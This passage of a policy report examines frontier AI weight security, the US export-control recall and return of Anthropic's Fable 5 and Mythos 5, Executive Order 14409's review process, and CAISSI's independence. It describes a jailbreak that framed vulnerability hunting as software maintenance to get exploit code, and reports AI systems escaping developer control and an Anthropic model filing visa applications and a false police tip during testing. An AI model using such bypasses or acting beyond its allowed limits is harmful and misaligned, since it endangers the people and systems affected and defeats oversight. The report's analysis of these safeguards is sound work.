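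Mandatory standards would probably achieve the most security and impose the highest costs. Strict requirements might persuade companies to stay out of either opt-in scheme. The researchers advise officials to choose according to how dangerous they think frontier AI could become, and think mandatory rules could be justified if the danger is catastrophic. Their comparison can't show which kind of regime best prevents theft, because too little data on the regulated companies' actual security is public.

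Some of their recommendations don't depend on that choice. They want NIST to write the missing standards, with pilot projects to test new controls first. They also recommend that a single federal agency be the main contact for AI companies, that intelligence agencies give more priority to threats against those companies, and that the government help vet the companies' employees.

### The level that leading developers have reached

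In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the leader of the SL5 Task Force noted that AI companies had not publicly stated their security levels and offered her own estimate. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had activated "AI Safety Level 3" protections. Despite the similar name, that level belongs to Anthropic's own scale and doesn't mean that the company had reached RAND's SL3.

The most specific public judgment comes from unnamed sources in a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3 (SL3) on RAND's scale. Another account of the same report, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), places both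 below SL3. The difference matters because SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. Even if the more favourable account is right, both companies would be exposed to routine operations by capable states.

This is weak evidence for a precise rating, since outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers counted controls or tried to break in. But it is consistent with RAND's view that the higher levels need measures that companies can't simply buy. In December 2026 the NSA said that foreign intelligence services were already "actively targeting" AI companies, according to Lotz (2026) in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*.

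### Objections to requiring more

Developers have reasons not to want SL4 or SL5. Strict controls slow research, and the measures most controversial among RAND's experts were those that would hurt productivity and collaboration. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND proposes separating the use of a model from the ability to read its weights, so that hundreds of researchers could run experiments through a narrow interface without ever receiving the file. The SL5 draft would similarly let AI-generated experiments run outside the enclaves. But training one model across several sites requires constantly exchanging large amounts of data, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that their transfer rules may make such training infeasible.

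The expense could also put small companies at a disadvantage to large ones, and American developers at a disadvantage to foreign rivals. Mitch and colleagues would limit this by reserving the strictest duties for the riskiest models, and suggest training compute as a rough measure of risk. Another answer is for the government to pay part of the expense. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. RAND also expects that SL5 would require help from the national security community. If the government wants weights protected against foreign intelligence services for the public's sake, there seems little reason for the developer alone to pay.

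A more basic objection is that no company may be able to keep out a determined state. Hackers have breached American intelligence agencies, which take security very seriously. A state that has already built its hacking tools can also use them on another target with little extra effort. But the objection is much stronger against SL5 than against SL4. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. A company that reached SL4 would force a state to use one of its scarcest operations to steal the weights. RAND also defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations, so a certificate promising that a state could not steal the weights would go beyond the definition.

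There is also no public test of compliance. Publishing the details of a company's defences would help attackers, so outsiders have to trust somebody's account of them. An assessor could examine the details in confidence and publish only the scope, date and result. Government testers could add evidence that private firms can't easily supply. Mitch and colleagues note that some government teams use classified intelligence to imitate the methods of states such as China and Russia. In one exercise, CISA's team spent eight months testing a federal agency's defences, whereas commercial tests typically last two or three. Failed attacks alone can't prove compliance, so an assessor would also check the controls one by one.

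### How an assessor would check access to weights

Suppose a company claims that only 40 employees can read a model's weights, and that each of them needs a colleague's approval every time. The assessor would start by reviewing the access policy, the list of authorised people with the reason for each, and an inventory of every copy of the weights. The inventory should include backups, versions saved during training and copies held by cloud providers or outside testers, because a rule that covers only the main copy protects very little.

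The assessor would next export the current permissions from the storage system, the system that holds the encryption keys and the system that manages staff accounts, and compare them with the list. Indirect access is easy to miss. An administrator might be able to add themselves to the authorised group. Or an automated account might read the weights to run the model, and 300 other engineers might be able to change that account's code without review. In that case 340 people could get at the weights, and the claim would be false even though the list of 40 was accurate.

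The next step is to test the controls. An authorised employee tries to open the weights without a second approval, and an employee without authorisation also tries to open them. A tester tries to send a large dummy file out of the protected network, while the assessor records whether anything blocks the transfer and how long the security team takes to respond. The assessor also picks past accesses from the logs and asks to see the approval for each. Since someone could have altered the logs, the assessor should also check who has permission to edit them.

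Interviews and site visits can reveal habits that don't appear in the records. Mitch and colleagues propose inspections that would include both, along with walkthroughs of how staff train models and respond to incidents. An engineer might mention that the team shares an approval account when a deadline is close, or an inspector might find an unlisted storage device in the server room. Permissions change whenever someone joins, leaves or switches teams, so the assessor would need to repeat the comparison regularly, preferably without notice.

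## On what basis did the US government block and then clear Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations its strongest models for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

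It is unclear whether the government approved the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that it had, in a story iTnews carried as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company made the weaker claim that officials knew about the release and didn't object. Neither source is named, and a lack of objection doesn't show that officials found the safeguards adequate.

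### The recall and the return

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, then got around Fable 5's safeguards by presenting a search for security flaws as ordinary software maintenance. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the model identified several vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House on 11 June, according to unnamed officials in POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told POLITICO that the administration had asked for feedback, so Amazon may not have raised the concern unprompted. Axios' sources said at least five other companies also called officials.

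At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive that required a licence before it could give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

On 26 June the department let more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, use Mythos 5 again (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Fable 5 stayed blocked until 30 June, when the department lifted the controls on both models. Customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

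### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the problem?

David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote on X that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports Sacks as saying that Amodei refused and that the administration reluctantly imposed the controls.

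Most of the detail comes from officials who spoke to POLITICO anonymously. They described three calls with Amodei that included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and much less serious than a universal jailbreak. The officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". One of them called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

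People close to Anthropic, also unnamed, denied that anyone had begged. They said the government called at about 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

Both accounts, including that of the senior White House official who criticised Amodei, say that he asked for more time and information and did not commit to withdrawing the model. Anthropic therefore did decline to withdraw it voluntarily that afternoon. But asking for more information about a flaw isn't the same as refusing to fix it, and Anthropic produced a fix by the end of the month. If the 90-minute deadline was real, withdrawal was probably the only thing the company could have done in time. Anthropic did have some information by that evening, however, having reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the directive.

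Officials may also have had a reason that neither side discussed publicly. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a single unnamed source who said officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. This is weak evidence, but if the source is right, a better classifier on Fable 5 would not resolve a concern about who was using Mythos.

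### Was the bypass dangerous?

Anthropic argued that Amazon's researchers had obtained nothing that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest line of models. Such a jailbreak would score low for capability gain on the severity scale Anthropic later drafted.

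Many outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She also argued that the problem "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders, who must find flaws before they can repair them (Kahn, *'Fix this code'*, 2026). About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Its organiser, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, said that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the action (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

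However, the comparison with weaker models shows only that the flaws in Amazon's examples were easy to find. It doesn't show what the same technique would yield on harder software, where Fable 5's underlying model might succeed and Haiku 4.5 would fail. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but this describes what the researchers obtained, not the most they could have obtained. A better test, which Anthropic's published comparison doesn't include, would apply the technique to software whose flaws only a model of Mythos's ability can find. If Fable 5 found them, the government's alarm would look much more reasonable.

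Anthropic also objected to the standard that the directive implied. It suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow ones. Anthropic concluded that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied that standard to every developer.

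An unnamed administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The official said that anything at that level or above would have to go through the administration, so that the government could check that its own national security systems were hardened enough. This amounts to a capability threshold defined by one company's product, which would explain why officials didn't act against less capable models with the same weakness. But it doesn't fully answer Anthropic, because developers of models above the threshold would still have to meet a demand that probably nobody can meet. It also makes release depend partly on how well the government has protected its own systems, which developers can't control.

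### What Lutnick's letters cite

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the controls through an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Two later letters relaxed the controls. The government did not publish the first letter when it took effect, but several news organisations obtained copies of the letters and quoted from them.

| Letter | Effect | Grounds given |
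|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic needs a licence to give any foreign national access to either model | Risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or similar countries obtain the models |
| 26 June | No licence needed to supply Mythos 5 to listed organisations and their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own | "Significant progress", an evaluation of diversion risks, and a finding that safeguards are appropriate |
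| 30 June | No licence needed for either model | Anthropic's commitments and an updated evaluation of diversion risk |

None of the quoted passages names a test, a pass mark or a required level of resistance to jailbreaks.

The first letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Officials told Anthropic about the bypass only verbally. The bypass may be linked to the risk that the letter cited, since a foreign intelligence officer with an ordinary account and a working jailbreak could get help with hacking. But the restriction was a poor match for that danger, because it covered Anthropic engineers from allied countries and would not by itself have stopped an American criminal from using the same jailbreak.

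Lawyers also doubted that the department had the authority to do this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter treated using a model over the internet as an export. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands, and those opinions were still on its website. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries to restrict foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models would enable. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the directive but dropped the case once access returned, so the lawsuit did not settle whether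 the department had the authority.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that, according to the second letter, the department had evaluated the models' "diversion risks" and Lutnick had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. Under the letter, Anthropic therefore no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex.

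"Safeguards" here seems to refer mainly to control over who could use the model, though the quoted passages don't define the word. The department cleared Mythos 5 while Fable 5 remained blocked, which would be a strange order if the word meant the classifiers and refusals that stop misuse, because Mythos 5 has fewer of them. The letter also limited Mythos 5 to named organisations, which reduces the risk of diversion even if the model is no harder to misuse. On this reading, the sentence is almost no evidence of whether Fable 5 could resist a jailbreak.

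The finding would be very hard to disprove because it names a model and its permitted users, but no attacker, success rate or end date. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

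The 30 June letter that cleared Fable 5 relied heavily on promises. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three that Lutnick cited, based on a copy of the letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic would proactively detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. A company with weak safeguards could make the same promises, so they are not evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were strong. They do give the government some leverage, because Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises. Cyber Security News reports that the department had also updated its evaluation of diversion risk, but doesn't describe the findings.

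Lutnick made a stronger claim in public than in the quoted parts of his letters. In a post on X, quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, he wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Readers could easily take this to mean that the model had been tested against known criteria and passed.

### The technical evidence for clearance

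Most of the technical evidence on record comes from Anthropic. Besides the comparison with weaker models, the company cited its new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It said that in the remaining cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* notes that the classifier acts on the request and leaves the model's abilities unchanged. A different technique could therefore still reach those abilities, and this evidence covers only Amazon's.

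When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the service sends it to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own comparison, so a user who repeats Amazon's experiment may still get much the same help. This matters little if the danger lay in what Fable 5 could do beyond Opus 4.8. But if officials were worried about the particular output in Amazon's report, the fix may have achieved very little. Anthropic also acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

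The remaining evidence concerns tests by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested "both our prior and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is the developer's summary of CAISI's opinion, and it does not include the number of attempts, a description of the attackers or a success rate, so readers cannot tell from it what level of risk the tests ruled out.

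The praise also covers the old safeguards, which were in place when the government blocked the model. If they were already extraordinarily strong, their general strength can't explain why the government found Fable 5 unacceptable on 12 June but acceptable on 30 June.

An unnamed US official gives a less flattering account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). According to the official, Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already resolved the issue. CAISI and the NSA replied that the changes weren't good enough, which led to further fixes, and the heads of various agencies then gradually approved them. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be strong against most attacks and still fail against one. If the official is right, government testers affected the outcome and must have had some idea of what would be good enough, but no published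 account gives the measure they used.

It is also unclear how much testing preceded the directive. The same official said the government ran its own tests "once it became apparent that the issue needed to be addressed", which could mean before or after 12 June. For the period before the controls took effect, POLITICO's sources describe only an NSA review of Amazon's findings.

S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, later defended the decision under questioning in Congress. He said that the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the department was responsible for that function, and cited CAISI. His testimony states that an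 evaluation took place, but does not describe what it measured or found.

### Which roles the Commerce Department filled

Of the four jobs in a certification scheme, the Commerce Department most clearly did the enforcing. It imposed the licence requirement, threatened penalties and kept the power to bring the controls back. It also made the formal decisions, in letters from Lutnick. Others seem to have influenced those decisions, since the unnamed official told Axios that Lutnick acted on 12 June at President Trump's direction.

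The department did at least part of the testing through CAISI, while the NSA reviewed Amazon's findings and, by the official's account, Anthropic's fixes. Officials may have had private criteria, but nobody published any, so a developer could not look up how to avoid the same treatment. The closest thing to a public criterion was an anonymous remark about Mythos's level of ability. From that, a developer might learn that its model needed review, but not how to pass.

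The tester and the decision-maker are in the same department, which makes it harder for outsiders to trust the result, especially when the evidence is not public. Kessler told Congress that there had been no interagency review of the directive and that none was required. Ordinary export licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an is-informed letter doesn't need their approval. Several agencies did join the technical talks after the directive.

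Without stated reasons, officials' motives were also open to suspicion. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its AI for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks said the dispute had nothing to do with the export controls. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argued that the department could end the speculation by stating publicly what the threat was, what steps would remove it and whether other models might have the same weakness. Outsiders could use published criteria to check whether other companies got the same treatment, though the criteria would not prove that officials acted impartially.

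### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready in the same weeks, and the government held it back without issuing an order. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked the company to limit the launch while the administration built its framework for testing new models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies that the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not for the government to approve each customer.

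Nobody had publicly reported a jailbreak of GPT-5.6 as the reason for the request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Sol, the strongest version, did not cross the "critical" threshold for cyber ability in the company's own safety framework and was competitive with an earlier Mythos model on one hacking benchmark. The request therefore fits the unnamed official's remark that any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. OpenAI complied but objected to this kind of process as a "long-term default", saying it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got access, with no law or process behind it.

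CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. In early July a source told Axios that the government had given the company a green light, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official disputed this description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official said decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" and cited Executive Order 14409, under which review is voluntary.

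The statement is easier to defend for GPT-5.6 than it would have been for Fable 5, because OpenAI never faced a licence requirement. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market. Later in July, a member of Congress asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

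## What does the US review framework require, and which agencies decide?

The pathway that Kessler wanted companies to follow comes from section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the directive against Anthropic. The signed order asks developers for a month of access to new models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this change the only major difference from a leaked draft that Trump had declined to sign because it was too regulatory.

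### The steps in section 3

The order gave agencies 60 days to produce a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. The process measures "advanced cyber capabilities", which the order doesn't define. Likely examples are finding unknown flaws in software and breaking into a defended network.

Officials also have to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Defense Department. Read strictly, that ambiguous wording lets the NSA director set the threshold but doesn't settle who applies it to a particular model. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, reads it as giving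 the director both jobs, and the order names nobody else to apply the threshold.

The review starts when a developer asks the government whether a model still under development meets the designation, which section 3 doesn't require it to do. Agencies share their assessments "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is over the threshold without learning by how much or on which tasks. More training could also push a model over the threshold a month after officials judged it to be below, and the order has no rule about when to ask again.

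The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer gave the government access on 1 March, the planned release to partners would come by 31 March. But the order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public might get the model in April or in August. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the government's 30 days. A cautious developer would also allow for the partner stage.

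The order doesn't specify what officials should do during those 30 days. It lists no tests, sets no pass mark and includes no step at which an agency approves the model. It provides for limits on how the government may use its access and for protection of the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.

Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together, to "promote secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. In Section 2 of the order, the White House told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches. It also told CISA to make covered models available, where appropriate, to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Together, these provisions let defenders use a powerful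 model to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same model. A preview could give them this advantage even if nobody tested the model's safeguards.

This threshold measures a model's cyber ability, so crossing it doesn't show that the model is secure. Two models with the same underlying abilities would both be covered, even if one had excellent safeguards and the other had none. Section 3 doesn't direct anyone to measure resistance to jailbreaks, inspect how the developer protects its weights or check that the developer can keep the model under control. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 was a failure of safeguards, so a benchmark of cyber ability wouldn't have revealed it. The threshold also wouldn't cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

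Section 3 of the order ends with the clause that rules out mandatory licensing. That clause applies only to what "this section" authorises, so agencies can't cite section 3 as authority to require a licence. They keep any powers they have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also states that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer that officials treated unfairly would have to sue under another law.

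### Which agencies decide

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work under section 3, and other officials have a right to be consulted.

| Body | What it does | Part in the review |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Collects foreign signals intelligence for the Defense Department and protects national security systems | Jointly builds the benchmark and framework; its director makes the determination |
| CISA | Defends civilian government networks and advises infrastructure operators | Jointly builds the benchmark and framework; its director is consulted on the determination |
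| Treasury | Manages federal finances and oversees much of the financial system | Jointly builds the benchmark and framework; forms the clearinghouse for software flaws |
| National Cyber Director | Advises the president on cybersecurity | Consulted on the framework and the determination |
| Science and technology adviser | Advises the president on science policy | Consulted on the framework and the determination |
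| Commerce | Houses NIST, CAISSI and the export control office | Consulted on the framework through NIST's director |

Commerce has a surprisingly small formal role. It employs the testers who worked on Fable 5's safeguards, and its export controls took the model off the market. But the order doesn't require the NSA director to consult Commerce when deciding whether to designate a model. The director can designate a model but has no power under the order to delay its release.

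The NSA also has its own use for these models. It breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and a model that finds unknown flaws would help with both. The order allows restrictions on use, but the detailed terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA may keep and exploit a flaw it finds during a preview. The NSA also determines which models are covered, and only covered models bring the 30-day preview. It therefore has an interest in finding that a model is covered, though this doesn't show that it would misjudge one.

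Liu mainly objects that the same official sets and applies the standard. If the threshold is too high, dangerous models escape review, and if it is too low, developers of ordinary models lose time. Either way, the office that made the mistake would have to notice it. The director must consult other officials, who might spot an error, but they all serve the same president and none has a veto. Liu would keep the benchmark classified and the final decision with government, but add assessors from outside the deciding agencies.

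Liu identifies a second gap, the lack of published criteria for trusted partners. A company that officials leave out has no way to show that it qualified. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, describes an extreme hypothetical in which the government secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. The think tank has no evidence that anything like this has happened, but nothing in section 3 would rule it out.

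In October the president added another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", to be led by national intelligence director Jay Clayton (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The name follows a late-September order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). Members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026), and the co-chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and a Pentagon undersecretary (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). Clayton's job is to coordinate federal AI efforts, and as intelligence director he already had a role coordinating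 the NSA's intelligence work. It is unclear whether he or the Force could overrule the NSA director about a particular model.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework. It didn't release the document, describe the testing metrics or say when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself isn't classified (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*), but the White House declined to disclose its contents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

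More than a month later, CBS News (2026) found that the White House still hadn't released the framework. It was still unreleased on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed some of what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, and whether a participating developer may also share its model with foreign governments. The White House appears not to have published the framework since.

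Britain's AI Security Institute was among the bodies that tested Fable 5's safeguards by attacking them before launch. If the framework barred developers from giving other governments access to covered models until the US review ended, developers would lose one of their most experienced outside testers during the review, or have to delay the launch to give the institute time to test.

Developers that publish their weights have a particular reason to want the rules in advance, because they can't begin with 20 customers and widen access later. They have to find any problems before release. But Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework, and that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published. The large companies' advantage is limited, because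 a small developer whose models are far below the threshold loses little by not knowing the procedure, though it can't easily find out how far below the threshold its models are.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. Developers could train their models on public tasks, even by accident, which would make high scores misleading. Publishing the tasks might also reveal unpatched software flaws or methods that the NSA itself uses. A list of the abilities that most worry American intelligence would help a foreign service decide what to build. Publishing the threshold would also carry some risk, since a developer could aim just below it to avoid review.

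None of this does much to justify keeping the procedure secret. A developer could know how to apply, what happens during the 30 days, who sees the results and how to contest a decision without learning any test questions. By leaving the framework unclassified, the government has more or less accepted that disclosing it wouldn't endanger national security. If officials want to keep commercial information private, they could redact it, and if they want to change the terms as they gain experience, they could publish revisions.

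Classification also makes the review less useful to the people it is meant to inform. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* objects that most staff at AI companies don't have security clearances. If the details of a result are classified, a company's few cleared employees might be unable to tell its engineers which ability put a model over the threshold. The engineers would then have to guess what to guard most heavily.

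### CAISSI and its independence

The Commerce Department's testing centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, NIST announced voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave the institute access to their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and it became CAISSI in autumn 2026.

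The centre is a small organisation with unstable leadership. The Associated Press reported in November that it is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

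The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The reports mattered because outsiders could compare them with what developers wrote about their own models. The NSA's results under the executive order are classified, so independent researchers can now check very little official evidence about new American models. For Fable 5's safeguards, they have only Anthropic's summary of the centre's findings.

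In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed this from the news site The Information, which cited a White House official. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier, according to a senior Commerce official. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which may be the same change. All the sources are anonymous, but the plan itself is fairly credible because the October account came partly from an official whose own office would gain authority.

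Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a tester with a larger budget would probably produce better evidence, but the officials receiving it would also be negotiating with companies. Cairncross was on the June calls with Amodei, and both men's offices asked OpenAI to limit the GPT-5.6 launch. A researcher might find it awkward to report a result that contradicted what those officials had already told a company. Nobody has produced evidence that officials have changed a finding, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing such a change while the centre publishes nothing.

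The administration's one direct reason for the move came from the White House official, who told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI. This is plausible, since at least three parts of the government had dealt with Anthropic in June, but better coordination doesn't require testers to report to the officials who negotiate. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISSI from the Associated Press. It replied that Trump had established the Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on risks from his science and technology advisers, and would ensure continued American leadership.

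### The September pact and the October reporting demand

On 29 September Trump and the heads of large technology companies announced the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The commitment followed reports of AI systems that had escaped their developers' control, and it deals mostly with that danger, whereas the executive order deals with what a hacker could do with a model.

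Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers in the pact: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. According to TechSpot, the companies agreed to have robust processes that keep their technology behaving as intended, and to resolve problems promptly. They are also to work with external auditors, who check that the controls and monitoring work and that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Board oversight could mean either oversight by each company's own directors or by the board that Trump said would oversee the safety of AI tools, whose members he didn't name.

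Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it sets out no consequences for a company that breaks it. It also appears to let companies choose their evaluators and keep the findings private. Such an audit could still be useful, since an outside specialist with good access might find a broken monitoring system that the company had missed. But a company could also choose a lenient auditor, and without a published report the public couldn't tell. There is also no common pass mark, because each company decides how it intends its models to behave. By November the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor whether companies were keeping their promises, according to the report carried by ABC News.

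The administration's tone changed within ten days. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website during testing. The department processed none of them, and an official said the model hadn't compromised any department systems. Philadelphia police separately said they had received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model. The Super Intelligence Force responded that AI companies must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm. Curi and colleagues quote its statement that this process "is not optional".

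The Force's statement cited a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies, probably the September pact. It called reporting a "critical national security obligation" but named no law that created the obligation and no penalty for failing to report. A company would therefore know that officials expect it to report incidents, but not how serious an incident must be or how soon "immediately" is.

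### How a voluntary scheme can bind

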